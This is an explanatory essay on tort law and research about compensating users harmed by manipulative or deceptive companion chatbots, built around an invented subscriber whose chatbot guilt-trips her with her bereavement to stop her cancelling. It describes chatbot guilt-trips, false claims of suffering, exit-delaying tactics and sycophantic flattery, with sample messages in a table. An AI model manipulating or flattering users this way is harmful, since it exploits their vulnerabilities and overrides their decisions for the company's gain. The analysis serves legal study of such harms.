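# Recognising and compensating non-material harms from manipulative or deceptive AI systems

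## What is a non-material harm, and which ones are chatbots said to cause?

A non-material harm is a harm other than a loss of money or property. Pain, grief, humiliation and fear are the usual examples. European lawyers call it non-material damage, while American lawyers call it non-economic or intangible harm. One accident can cause both kinds of harm. If a driver breaks a cyclist's leg, the hospital bill and lost wages are material harms, and the pain is a non-material one. Courts will generally make the driver pay for both, but they are much less willing to award money for suffering without a physical injury.

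Many complaints about conversational AI describe suffering without physical injury or much financial loss. Users accuse chatbots of exploiting their loneliness, making them emotionally dependent, or talking them out of decisions they had already made. (Some complaints are far graver, and families have sued chatbot makers in American courts over deaths.) The remedies a court can give such a user depend on the kind of harm she alleges and how the chatbot influenced her.

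### The legal vocabulary

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue. The person who sues is the claimant (in America, the plaintiff), and the person or company sued is the defendant. Damage means the harm itself, while damages are the money a court orders the defendant to pay. Most damages are compensatory, meaning they are meant to put the claimant, as far as money can, where she would have been without the wrong. Nominal damages are a token sum awarded when the defendant infringed the claimant's right but the claimant has shown no loss. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish especially bad conduct and deter others.

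In negligence, the tort of causing harm by carelessness, a claimant must prove damage, so the claim fails if the court does not accept the harm as damage. Battery, an unlawful touching, requires no such proof, and a claimant who wins will get at least a nominal sum.

Lawyers sort harm into roughly four classes: financial loss, bodily injury, recognised psychiatric illness (a diagnosable condition such as major depression), and mental harm short of such an illness, including shame, worry and ordinary grief. Financial loss is the easiest to measure, although negligence law limits claims for financial loss that occurs without injury or damage to property. *Righting mental harms* (Teff, 2009) explains that in English law a person who suffers even a minor cut through someone's negligence is in principle entitled to damages, while a person with a purely mental harm gets nothing in negligence unless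 it amounts to a recognisable psychiatric illness. The Scottish Law Commission described the same rule in Scotland, where courts award no damages for mere grief or distress.

### Why courts are wary of distress

The fullest explanation comes from *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997, reproduced by FindLaw), a US Supreme Court case about asbestos. Michael Buckley, a railroad pipefitter, worked in asbestos dust for about an hour a day between 1985 and 1988. A class on asbestos in 1987 left him afraid of cancer. One of his experts put his added risk of death at 1 to 5 per cent, the other at 1 to 3 per cent. The railroad conceded that it had been negligent, but Buckley had no symptoms, and the Court held that he could recover nothing for his distress unless he showed symptoms of a disease.

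The case arose under a federal statute for railroad workers, but the Court drew its reasons from the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and much of the Commonwealth. It reasoned that judges and juries have trouble telling serious claims of distress from trivial ones, that liability might have no predictable limit, and that there might be very many claims. Buckley's evidence showed the first difficulty. The trial court had noted that he kept smoking against medical advice, that he did not transfer to other work when he could have, and that his doctor never referred him to a psychologist. The appeal court had pointed instead to workers' complaints to supervisors. Justice Breyer, writing for the Court, remarked that both kinds of evidence bore only indirectly on whether the distress was real and how bad it was. He also cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had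 been exposed to asbestos at work, and asked whether early payments for fear would leave less money for those who later fell ill.

Breyer also pointed out that common law courts compensate distress only in fixed categories of cases, such as those where it accompanies a physical injury. The categories are meant to "deny courts the authority to undertake a case by case examination" of whether the distress is genuine. A claimant who falls outside all of them loses even if nobody doubts that her distress is real.

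These worries also apply to chatbots, some of them more strongly. A company may serve the same product to millions of people, and if one user can be compensated for distress over a message, perhaps the others can too. Proof is a little easier than it was for Buckley if the company keeps a word-for-word record of the conversation, but a record of what the chatbot wrote is only limited evidence of what the user felt.

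In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada dropped the requirement that claimants prove a recognised psychiatric illness. According to Mondaq's *Saadati v Moorhead*, a commentary on the case, Justice Brown reasoned that claimants with bodily injuries need not prove a recognisable physical illness, so requiring more for mental injury gives unequal protection. The injury must instead be "serious and prolonged" and go beyond the ordinary upsets of life in society, according to *The Supreme Court concludes there is no need to prove psychiatric illness*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Medical evidence may also support dropping the requirement. *Liability for psychological and psychiatric harm* (2014), an article in the *Medical Law Review*, argues that the legal criteria conflict with psychiatric research, so courts may turn away deserving claimants and compensate less deserving ones.

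English reformers were more cautious. In its *Liability for Psychiatric Illness* project, the Law Commission sought to allow more claims for illness while still guarding against uncontrolled liability, but the government did not adopt even that proposal. In its 1998 report, the Commission doubted that fraudulent claims were a strong reason to restrict liability. It was more concerned about the possible number of genuine claims.

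These rules all concern carelessness. Courts have been more willing to compensate distress that a defendant inflicted on purpose, so it matters how a chatbot got its user to do something.

### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

An invented case illustrates the differences. Maria is an adult who pays 20 euros a month for a companion chatbot, a conversational AI system designed or used to sustain a personal relationship with its user. She talks to it for two hours a day. When she tries to cancel, the chatbot replies that it will suffer if she leaves, and it mentions a bereavement she once told it about. She stays subscribed for eight months longer than she wanted. She is distressed and ashamed but has no psychiatric diagnosis.

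The chatbot could have tried to keep her in other ways:

| Kind of influence | How it works | A message to Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Gives her reasons or offers that she can weigh | "If the price is the problem, the yearly plan works out at 12 euros a month." |
| Coercion | Leaves her no acceptable alternative | "If you cancel, I will send your sister everything you told me about her." |
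| Deception | Gives her a false belief | "Your contract runs until December, so you can't cancel yet." (She pays by the month.) |
| Manipulation | Gets the result without properly engaging her judgment | "I will suffer if you go. You know what it is to lose someone." |

The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum point out in *Online Manipulation* (2019) that persuasion and coercion both work in the open. Someone who gives in to a threat has lost her options, but she knows what is happening and could explain afterwards why she complied. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), defines coercion as the threat or use of force, and would extend the term to an employer's threat of dismissal. He gives the standard definition of deception as intentionally causing a false belief, which does not require a false statement. An airline that advertises a ticket at "just $199" and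 leaves out $100 of fees has deceived its customers without lying.

Manipulation is harder to define. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, proposed that an influence on people's choices is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to reflect and deliberate. Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. The word also makes manipulation a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising as a clear case and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage near the borderline. The standard is objective, so Maria's own opinion of whether the chatbot engaged her judgment would not settle whether it manipulated her.

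Sunstein gives guilt trips as an example of manipulation. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he told his interviewer how sad he would be if people disliked his book, mentioned his two children and two dogs, and then said he had just committed an act of manipulation. Maria's chatbot made a similar plea and also reminded her of her bereavement. Its message was manipulative whether or not an AI system can suffer. If it cannot, the first half of the message was also deceptive, though the reminder of her bereavement was true.

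Whether Susser and his co-authors would agree depends on what Maria understood, because they define manipulation as hidden influence, which typically works by exploiting a weakness in how a person decides. An open guilt trip does not qualify. Someone who knowingly gives in to one has acted on bad reasons or, if she could not resist, has been coerced. On this account, the plea was not manipulation if Maria recognised it as an attempt to keep a subscriber. But if she took it for a spontaneous outburst, and the company had in fact tuned the system to reduce cancellations, then its purpose was hidden from her. The case would then resemble one that Susser and his co-authors imagine, in which the public discovers that the alcohol lobby paid for the health warnings on cigarette packets to get smokers drinking.

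The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes an obvious difficulty for this view, which is that people ordinarily call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Philosophers who want to count such cases as manipulation have treated it as pressure that falls short of coercion, or as trickery that can instil misplaced emotions as well as false beliefs. Maria's guilt towards a piece of software could plausibly count as a misplaced emotion.

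Sunstein's definition has a difficulty of its own, which is that someone has to decide how much engagement is enough. Susser and colleagues argue that this builds a value judgment into the concept and leads to trouble. If police are right to trick a kidnapper, then presumably they engaged the kidnapper's judgment as much as they ought to have done, and it is no longer clear why the trick counts as manipulation. Sunstein has an answer: "sufficiently" measures how much reflection took place, and whether the manipulation was justified is a separate question. That rescues the kidnapping case, but it still leaves a judge without a threshold. The hidden-influence view at least gives a court a fact to investigate, namely what the user knew. It does so at the price of excluding the open emotional pressure that many users complain of, so Sunstein's broader definition is the better starting point here.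 (AI researchers, who need something they can measure, have definitions of their own.)

Both accounts require an intention to influence. A chatbot probably does not have intentions in the sense a court would need, so a claimant would do better to show that the company that designed it intended to influence users.

Sunstein also explains that lawmakers have mostly left manipulation alone because it is everywhere, in advertising, politics and family life, and much of it does little harm. He thinks the case for a legal response is stronger when the manipulator is self-interested and succeeds in bypassing the other person's judgment. Both seem true of a company that collects eight extra months of fees. Even so, Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, would begin by banning the most egregious practices.

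### Four kinds of harm, and which of them Maria has

The alleged harms of conversational AI fall into four groups: distress, psychiatric illness, emotional dependence, and loss of autonomy in itself. They often occur together, but courts treat them very differently.

Psychiatric illness is the easiest non-material harm to bring before a court, because a diagnosis gives the judge evidence beyond the claimant's word, but such claims can still fail. In *Paul and another v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court rejected, by six to one, claims from people who said they had become ill after seeing a close relative die, or finding the relative just after death, when doctors had allegedly failed to diagnose or treat the fatal condition. English law allows such claims only as an exception, for relatives who witness an accident, and the court held that these deaths were not accidents.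 A parent who falls ill after a child's death would have to overcome that rule, but a chatbot user who falls ill herself would not.

Compensation is harder to get for distress without a diagnosed illness. Courts do award it, but usually in addition to compensation for another injury, or under particular torts and statutes that do not require an illness.

Emotional dependence means reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce and that crowds out other parts of life. It doesn't fit well into the legal classes. If a psychiatrist diagnoses an underlying illness, the claimant can sue for the illness. If not, she may have trouble showing even distress, because a dependent user can feel content while her subscription lasts. Her heavy use is weaker evidence that she liked the product than the company will claim. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters interview,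 Sunstein described research on students who wanted about 50 or 100 dollars to give up social media for a month, yet said they would pay to be off it if everyone else in their group were off too.

Loss of autonomy is the hardest of these harms to recognise. It means losing a choice that was one's own to make, and it may cause no distress or expense. Susser and colleagues give the example of friends who know that you worry about your weight and secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol. You stay sober that evening, as you agree you should have done, and never find out why. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation and as a real harm, but a court that looked only for distress or financial loss would find no damage.

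Maria cannot claim psychiatric illness, since she has no diagnosis. She can claim distress, but in England she would need a legal basis other than negligence, and under the Canadian test she would have to show that her shame was serious as well as long-lasting. She could argue dependence, because she found it hard to leave and spent nearly 500 hours on the chatbot over the extra eight months, at two hours a day. But nothing in her story shows that it displaced her friends, her work or her sleep. Loss of autonomy fits her case best, because she had decided to cancel and the chatbot's messages undid that decision. She also paid about 160 euros in fees that she had meant to stop paying. This is ordinary financial loss and the only item she has receipts for, but few lawyers would take a case for it alone.

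## Do chatbots manipulate people, and can one person's harm be traced to it?

Whichever harm Maria sues over, she must prove that the chatbot caused it. She needs research on what such messages do to people in general, and evidence that they did it to her. The research improved in 2025, when several teams ran randomised trials, which assign people to different versions of a chatbot by chance. If the groups end up different, the version is probably the reason. A survey of existing users cannot show that chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

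### Messages that keep users from leaving

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, the closest situation in the research to Maria's attempt to cancel. The researchers first tested six popular apps. A language model played the user in 200 conversations per app, saying goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers sorted the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies used an emotional tactic to hold the user back, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never used one, so companies can evidently build companions without these tactics.

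These figures use a broad definition of manipulation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"), which a court applying Sunstein's test might regard as ordinary friendliness. In about a fifth of the manipulative replies, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it, which is closer to what Maria received.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a randomly chosen reply. A separate group of 1,137 people only read a short exchange of this kind and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

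| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| A plea: the chatbot exists only for the user and needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| A pretence of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

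Every tactic kept people talking longer than the neutral reply did. Questionnaires suggested that people stayed out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Guilt did not explain the effect either, which De Freitas and colleagues had partly expected, since guilt usually needs an established relationship and these people had known the chatbot for 15 minutes. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back. In three quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in more than 40 per cent, the person was being polite.

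This is good evidence that a message can delay someone who has decided to leave, but much weaker evidence about Maria. The delays lasted seconds or minutes, and the participants were being paid and were ending a chat rather than a subscription. None of them had confided a bereavement that the chatbot could use. The company could also cite the last column of the table, which shows that a plea like the one Maria got made people more inclined to quit.

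### Flattery and judgement

A chatbot can also influence what users think of their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users or flatter them too much. Eleven models endorsed what users had done, or proposed to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. (Companies have since replaced many of these models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure may not describe current ones.)

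The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or one designed not to flatter. Those who were flattered rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, or roughly 25 per cent higher. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, a drop of 10 per cent. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a dispute. In one of those experiments, telling participants that the advice came from a person or from an AI made no significant difference, which weakens the case for laws that rely on labelling chatbots.

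In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the flattering replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. A company that trains its model on users' approval may therefore make it flattering without intending to. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or their point of view, so it could mislead a user by omission.

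The experiments measured opinions and intentions after one conversation and did not check whether participants later apologised. They also compared a flattering chatbot with one that was readier to disagree, so some of the difference may come from the second chatbot talking people out of their position.

### Attachment, dependence and loneliness

Dependence takes longer to develop, and two trials followed people for four weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed interest in the relationship. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, and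 another 1,506 had only one conversation.

On a scale of 0 to 100, people who used a warm version of the chatbot were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended than people who used a cold one. They also felt 10 points better understood and were 6 points more likely to want AI companionship in future. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones at first, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Psychologists regard wanting something more while liking it less as an early sign of dependence, and 23 per cent of participants showed this pattern. The effects were strongest for a moderately warm chatbot and weaker for a very warm one, which users seem to have found off-putting.

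However, Kirk and colleagues found no effect on health. After a month, people who used warm and cold versions had nearly identical scores for depression, anxiety and well-being, and the difference in loneliness and social contact was too small to distinguish from chance. Warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points right after a conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks. People told to discuss emotional problems ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people told to discuss politics. This looks more like a missed benefit than harm, because those who discussed emotional problems did no worse than people who had used the chatbot only once.

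*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the time of year.

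The differences between versions were small, and not all were in the direction one might expect. Users of the expressive voice scored about 0.1 lower for emotional dependence, on a five-point scale, than people who typed. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. These comparisons are imperfect because they hold time spent constant, although the version itself affected how long people used the chatbot.

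The trial's best-known finding is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let participants decide how long to use it. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone whose marriage broke down in the second week might both use the chatbot more and feel lonelier because of the breakdown. Participants also used the chatbot much less than Maria, who spends two hours a day on hers. Their average was just over five minutes a day, and the maximum was 28 minutes.

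Chatbots can also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness because users felt heard. Maria's company would certainly raise this, but relief in earlier months would not address her complaint about how the company treated her when she tried to leave.

Trials of this size also miss rare harms. If a chatbot made one user in 10,000 seriously ill, a trial with 2,000 participants would most likely contain no such case. Finding no average effect on health is therefore reassuring about ordinary users over a month, but it does not rule out harm to very vulnerable users, or to anyone over a year.

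### How often it happens in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of lost judgement in real conversations. It distinguished between distortion of a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements and actions, and separated conversations with the potential for distortion from those with evidence that it had taken place. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, and evidence of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent. Evidence of distorted actions appeared in 0.018 per cent, and the analysis found no actual case of distorted value judgements.

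These proportions are tiny, but at 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent is about 76,000 conversations. The proportions are probably a poor guide to companion apps, because technical work such as programming, which carried minimal risk, made up about 40 per cent of use. They also don't measure how many people were affected, since one troubled user may account for many conversations. A transcript may not include what a user did after closing the app, and it cannot show what the user would have believed without the conversation.

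### From "can cause" to "did cause"

American courts often divide causation into two questions, especially in cases about drugs and chemicals. A claimant must show both that the alleged cause can produce this kind of harm (general causation) and that it did so in their case (specific causation).

On general causation, Maria has fairly good evidence that a chatbot's design can increase attachment and that a well-timed message can delay a user's leaving. She has no evidence from these trials that four weeks of use makes the average person ill, but this matters less to her because she has no diagnosis. Nobody has tested whether a plea can keep a subscriber for eight months.

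To decide specific causation, courts usually start with the but-for test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. In Maria's case, the court would ask whether she would have left without the messages. The messages do not have to be the only cause. If her grief and the chatbot's exploitation of it together kept her from leaving, and neither alone would have done so, both are causes.

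Whether Maria's harm can be traced to the chatbot's messages depends a good deal on what the court compares them with. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, define harm by comparison with two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A court would normally use the second, because selling Maria a companion was not a wrong in itself. It should therefore compare the messages with an ordinary reply from the same chatbot, such as a confirmation that her subscription has ended. For this comparison, it matters less than it first appears that the trials had no chatbot-free group. Kirk and colleagues compared warm and cold versions, which is close to the comparison a court would need.

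The answer may also differ from one harm to another. Maria had decided to cancel, so without the messages she would probably have saved most of the 160 euros. Her distress is harder to trace to the messages, because she might have missed the chatbot and been unhappy for a while even if she had left on the day she first tried. She can claim only for the distress that the messages added.

### Why an average does not settle one case

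Suppose a trial finds that 10 per cent of users who receive pleading messages become dependent, compared with 6 per cent of those who do not. A user who received the messages and became dependent sues.

Imagine 100 users who received the messages. Ten become dependent. Six of them would have become dependent anyway, so the messages made the difference for the other four. Without further evidence, nobody can tell whether the claimant is one of the four or one of the six, so the probability that the messages caused her dependence is:

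(10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.4, or 40 per cent.

In a civil case, the claimant must usually show that her version is more likely than not, or above 50 per cent probable. She fails here because the probability that the company harmed her is only 40 per cent. If all ten users sued on this evidence, all ten would lose, although the company had harmed four of them.

The probability of causation can also be calculated from the relative risk, which is the risk with the messages divided by the risk without them. The formula is 1 − (1 ÷ relative risk), so the probability passes 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2. Here the relative risk is about 1.67, and it would exceed 2 only if more than 12 per cent of the users who received the messages became dependent. Some American courts have treated a doubling of risk as a threshold in drug and chemical cases, while others treat it as one piece of evidence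 among several.

The 40 per cent figure assumes, among other things, that the messages caused the gap between 10 and 6 per cent, rather than chance or differences between the people in the two groups. A randomised trial can support that assumption, but a correlation with heavy use cannot.

The calculation also assumes that the claimant is like the average participant. Suppose one user in ten is recently bereaved, and 30 per cent of these users become dependent with the messages and 10 per cent without. The averages for all users could still be 10 and 6 per cent, but the probability that the messages caused a bereaved claimant's dependence would be 20 out of 30, or 67 per cent. Her claim would succeed only if it were judged on the figures for bereaved users.

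Finally, it assumes that the messages never protect anyone from dependence, which is doubtful for chatbots. Pleading made people in the goodbye experiments more inclined to quit. Suppose it drives away two of the six users who would have become dependent without it. Then only four of the ten dependent users would have become dependent anyway, and the messages caused the other six cases, or 60 per cent. The trial would still show 10 and 6 per cent, so 40 per cent is a minimum. But the claimant has the burden of proof, so she would need some evidence that the messages had driven such users away.

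The same calculation can be applied to the figures from Kirk and colleagues. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern of wanting more and liking less. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, there was one more for every 11. Together with the published odds ratios (1.28 and 1.70), this implies relative risks of about 1.2 and 1.5. The probability that the chatbot caused the pattern in any one person who showed it would be roughly 18 per cent in the first comparison and 34 per cent in the second. Both are well below 50 per cent, and the pattern is far milder than the dependence a claimant would allege.

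### Evidence about one user

A claimant therefore needs evidence about herself, or much better evidence about people in her position. Chatbot companies may have both. In American litigation the claimant can demand relevant internal records before trial. (In some cases EU product law also helps claimants with presumptions.)

The chat log would be the most useful record for Maria. It should show when she tried to cancel, what the chatbot replied and what she did next. If she wrote that she was leaving, read the plea and answered that she would stay, the order of events is strong evidence that the plea changed her mind. If she went quiet and never cancelled, the company can say that she forgot or changed her mind for other reasons. The log would also show whether the chatbot made its plea once or every month, which matters because a single message would only weakly explain eight months of payments.

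The company's own experiments could be even more useful. Many online businesses run A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a page or message to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Suppose Maria's company tested its cancellation messages and found that 20 per cent of users who saw a plain confirmation were still subscribers a month later, compared with 50 per cent of those who saw the plea. Of every 50 users who stayed after seeing the plea, 30 stayed because of it. That is 60 per cent, which passes the legal test. Such a result could also show that the company knew what the plea did and chose to keep it. But it would cover only the period the company measured, so a one-month test would provide little evidence about the eighth month.

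Records of the chatbot's memory could show that the system had stored information about Maria's bereavement and retrieved it when she tried to leave. A designer's instruction to use personal details at that moment would be even stronger evidence. Both would be good evidence of how the company treated her, but weaker evidence of how that treatment affected her. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although that chatbot was not using the memory to stop anyone from leaving.

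### What the company will answer

The company is likely to argue that Maria was already vulnerable. She was grieving before she tried to cancel, and grief alone could explain her distress. This is a legitimate argument about causation, and the company does not have to pay for suffering that her bereavement would have caused anyway.

The company cannot go further and argue that the message would not have harmed a tougher customer. Under a long-standing common law rule, a defendant takes the victim as found. In the textbook example, someone who wrongfully strikes a person with an unusually thin skull must pay for the whole injury, even if the blow would only have bruised anyone else. Courts have also applied the rule to psychological weakness.

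The rule only concerns how much the defendant must pay. The claimant still has to prove a wrong and show that it harmed her. In negligence cases about mental harm, courts may also ask whether the conduct would foreseeably have harmed a person of ordinary resilience, unless the defendant knew that the claimant was fragile. Maria can argue that this exception applies, because she had told the chatbot about the bereavement and it brought the subject up, so the company's system at least held the information.

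The company will add that Maria is an adult who used the product voluntarily and could have cancelled on any day of those eight months. A free and informed decision by the claimant, or an independent act by somebody else, can break the chain of causation between a wrong and later harm. But courts are reluctant to let a defendant rely on a reaction it was trying to produce, and the plea was meant to make her stay. The company's argument gets stronger with time. By the sixth month she might have had new reasons to stay, or a friend might have persuaded her to give the chatbot another chance. A court could reasonably find that the messages caused her to stay for the first few months but not the rest.

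Even if causation is proved, Maria's own carelessness may reduce the award in a negligence claim (the GDPR has its own approach to a claimant's conduct). *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main American rules. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the claimant's share of the fault, so a person who is 30 per cent at fault for a loss of 1,000 dollars receives 700. Under a common variant, the claimant receives nothing if their share reaches 50 per cent. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which some states keep, any fault by the claimant defeats the claim.

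### How mock jurors divide the blame

Under these rules, it matters how jurors divide fault when an AI system is involved. The system cannot be sued, so jurors who want to blame it have to blame somebody else instead. Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame by asking 199 American participants to judge two of four short scenarios each. The scenarios involved criminals cloning a voice to fake a kidnapping, a man following an AI-written diet plan passed on by a friend, an author's manuscript leaking, and an AI agent deleting business data.

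Participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

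In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), participants moved at least part of the AI's share to the victim or the user rather than all of it to the company. Three participants began with the same split: 10 per cent for the victim, 40 for the company, 35 for the user and 15 for the AI. The first moved the whole 15 to the company. The second spread it roughly in proportion to the existing shares, which gave the victim 12, the company 47 and the user 41. The third raised the victim to 25 and the user to 45, and cut the company to 30.

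The 73 per cent figure overstates the problem because it includes people who, like the second participant, merely scaled everything up. The stricter measure counts only blame that reached the victim or user beyond such scaling, and gives 26 out of 95, or 27 per cent.

The diet scenario is the most worrying for someone like Maria. The victim had kidney problems and ignored advice to see a doctor, and the researchers wrote the story so that he would deserve about half the blame. Participants gave him 64 per cent on average, so he would recover nothing in a state with a 50 per cent bar. Jurors may therefore treat a claimant's vulnerability as a failure to look after herself, even where the defendant is legally responsible for harm made worse by that vulnerability.

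In the last stage, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money. Among those who saw rules with a sharp cut-off, such as the 50 per cent bar, only 10 of 258 judgements moved across it. In the comparison group, whose rules had no cut-off, 3 of 131 judgements crossed the same point. None of the four rules had a statistically clear effect on its own, but together they produced a small shift of about 4 percentage points towards outcomes that favoured the victim. Jurors who blame the victim too much are therefore unlikely to correct themselves when they learn that she will get nothing.

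The participants each read a paragraph online, without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors to argue with, and every scenario involved an accident. The user and the victim were also always different people. Maria is both, so blame that shifted to either one in the experiment would count against her. But none of the scenarios involved a company that had designed its product to influence the victim's feelings, and jurors might be much harder on such a company.

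## Do the dignitary torts cover manipulation?

Even if Maria can prove that the chatbot's messages harmed her, she must still show that the company committed a legal wrong. She has no psychiatric illness to sue over, so she would turn to the dignitary torts, which are civil wrongs against a person's dignity rather than their body or finances. In American law these include offensive battery, false imprisonment, defamation, four privacy torts and intentional infliction of emotional distress (IIED). Each has its own elements, all of which a claimant must prove.

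American courts often take those elements from the Restatements, summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and judges. *Justifying and Categorizing Tort Doctrines* (Simons, 2022) compares the elements of different torts, drawing on Simons's work as chief drafter of the Restatement volume on intentional torts. Battery and false imprisonment require no significant harm, because the wrong is complete once the defendant has touched or confined the victim. Defamation requires harm to reputation, most privacy claims require "highly offensive" conduct, and IIED requires conduct that is "extreme and outrageous".

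### Battery and false imprisonment

A person commits battery by intentionally causing contact with someone without their consent, if the contact is harmful or offensive. *Virtual Dignitary Torts* (Takhshid, 2025) shows that courts have interpreted "contact" broadly. Hitting someone with a thrown stone counts, and some courts have accepted fumes and radiation. In *Fisher v. Carrousel Motor Hotel* (1967), an employee at a Texas hotel snatched a plate from Fisher, a Black man, and told him that the restaurant did not serve Black people. Nobody touched Fisher's body and he did not fear injury, but the court upheld damages for his humiliation because the plate was so closely connected with his person.

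A conversation involves no such contact. The Restatement calls contact a "genuine requirement" and says that causing offence is not enough to meet it. Even if there were contact, Maria would have trouble proving that the company had the required purpose. Simons and his fellow drafters proposed liability for anyone who touches a person knowing that this particular person will be highly offended, such as someone who puts a butterfly on the skin of a person with a phobia of butterflies. The Institute accepted this only where the primary purpose is to give offence, and a company that exploits a known weakness to keep a subscriber has a different purpose.

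False imprisonment means intentionally confining someone within fixed boundaries without their consent. A locked door or a threat of force can confine a person, but moral pressure cannot, and Maria could put down her phone at any time.

Simons describes autonomy as a reason for several of these torts. Battery protects the right to decide who may touch one's body, and false imprisonment the right to decide where one goes. Maria's complaint is also based on autonomy, but neither tort protects decisions in general.

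### Defamation and the privacy torts

Defamation requires a false statement about the claimant, made to at least one other person, that damages her reputation. The chatbot's messages went only to Maria, and its statement about suffering concerned the chatbot itself. If it had told her sister that Maria was unstable, Maria might be able to sue, but only for the damage to her sister's opinion of her.

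The four privacy torts have separate rules. Intrusion upon seclusion requires a highly offensive intrusion into someone's private affairs. Maria told the chatbot about her bereavement herself, so the company did not pry. She can fairly object that she confided in it for comfort and never agreed to let the company use her grief against her, but this tort mainly concerns how someone obtained information, not how they used it. (English courts award damages for loss of control over private information under a separate tort.) Public disclosure of private facts and false light both require publicity, and nobody else saw the messages.

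The fourth tort, appropriation of likeness, is more promising than it sounds. It applies when someone uses another person's name or likeness for their own benefit, and courts have extended it from photographs to voices. In one case Takhshid describes, the court ruled for the game-show host Vanna White after Samsung dressed a robot in a blonde wig and an evening gown to evoke her. Takhshid would go further and protect a "digital persona" that includes some personal data. On that view, Maria could argue that the company profited from part of her identity. But Samsung showed its robot to the public, while the company used Maria's history only on Maria herself, so a court would have to extend the tort again.

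### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

IIED applies when a defendant intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress by extreme and outrageous conduct. It requires no contact, confinement or audience. Courts developed the tort in the twentieth century for cases that older torts did not cover. In *State Rubbish Collectors Association v. Siliznoff* (1952), members of a trade association threatened a man with violence and economic ruin to make him give in to their demands over business accounts. He vomited from fright and missed several days of work. Assault requires a threat of immediate harm, which the members had not made, but the California Supreme Court still upheld an award in his favour. IIED can therefore apply to pressure intended to change someone's decision.

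But its two thresholds are high. Ordinary insults and unkindness are not outrageous, and the distress must be more than a reasonable person could be expected to endure. Maria's best argument is that conduct can become outrageous when the defendant knows the victim is especially vulnerable. Repetition would also help her claim. Takhshid cites *Lopez v. Trahan* (2025), in which a New York court let a claim go forward because a jury could find that an employer's regular screaming, berating and physical assaults amounted to a deliberate campaign and an abuse of power.

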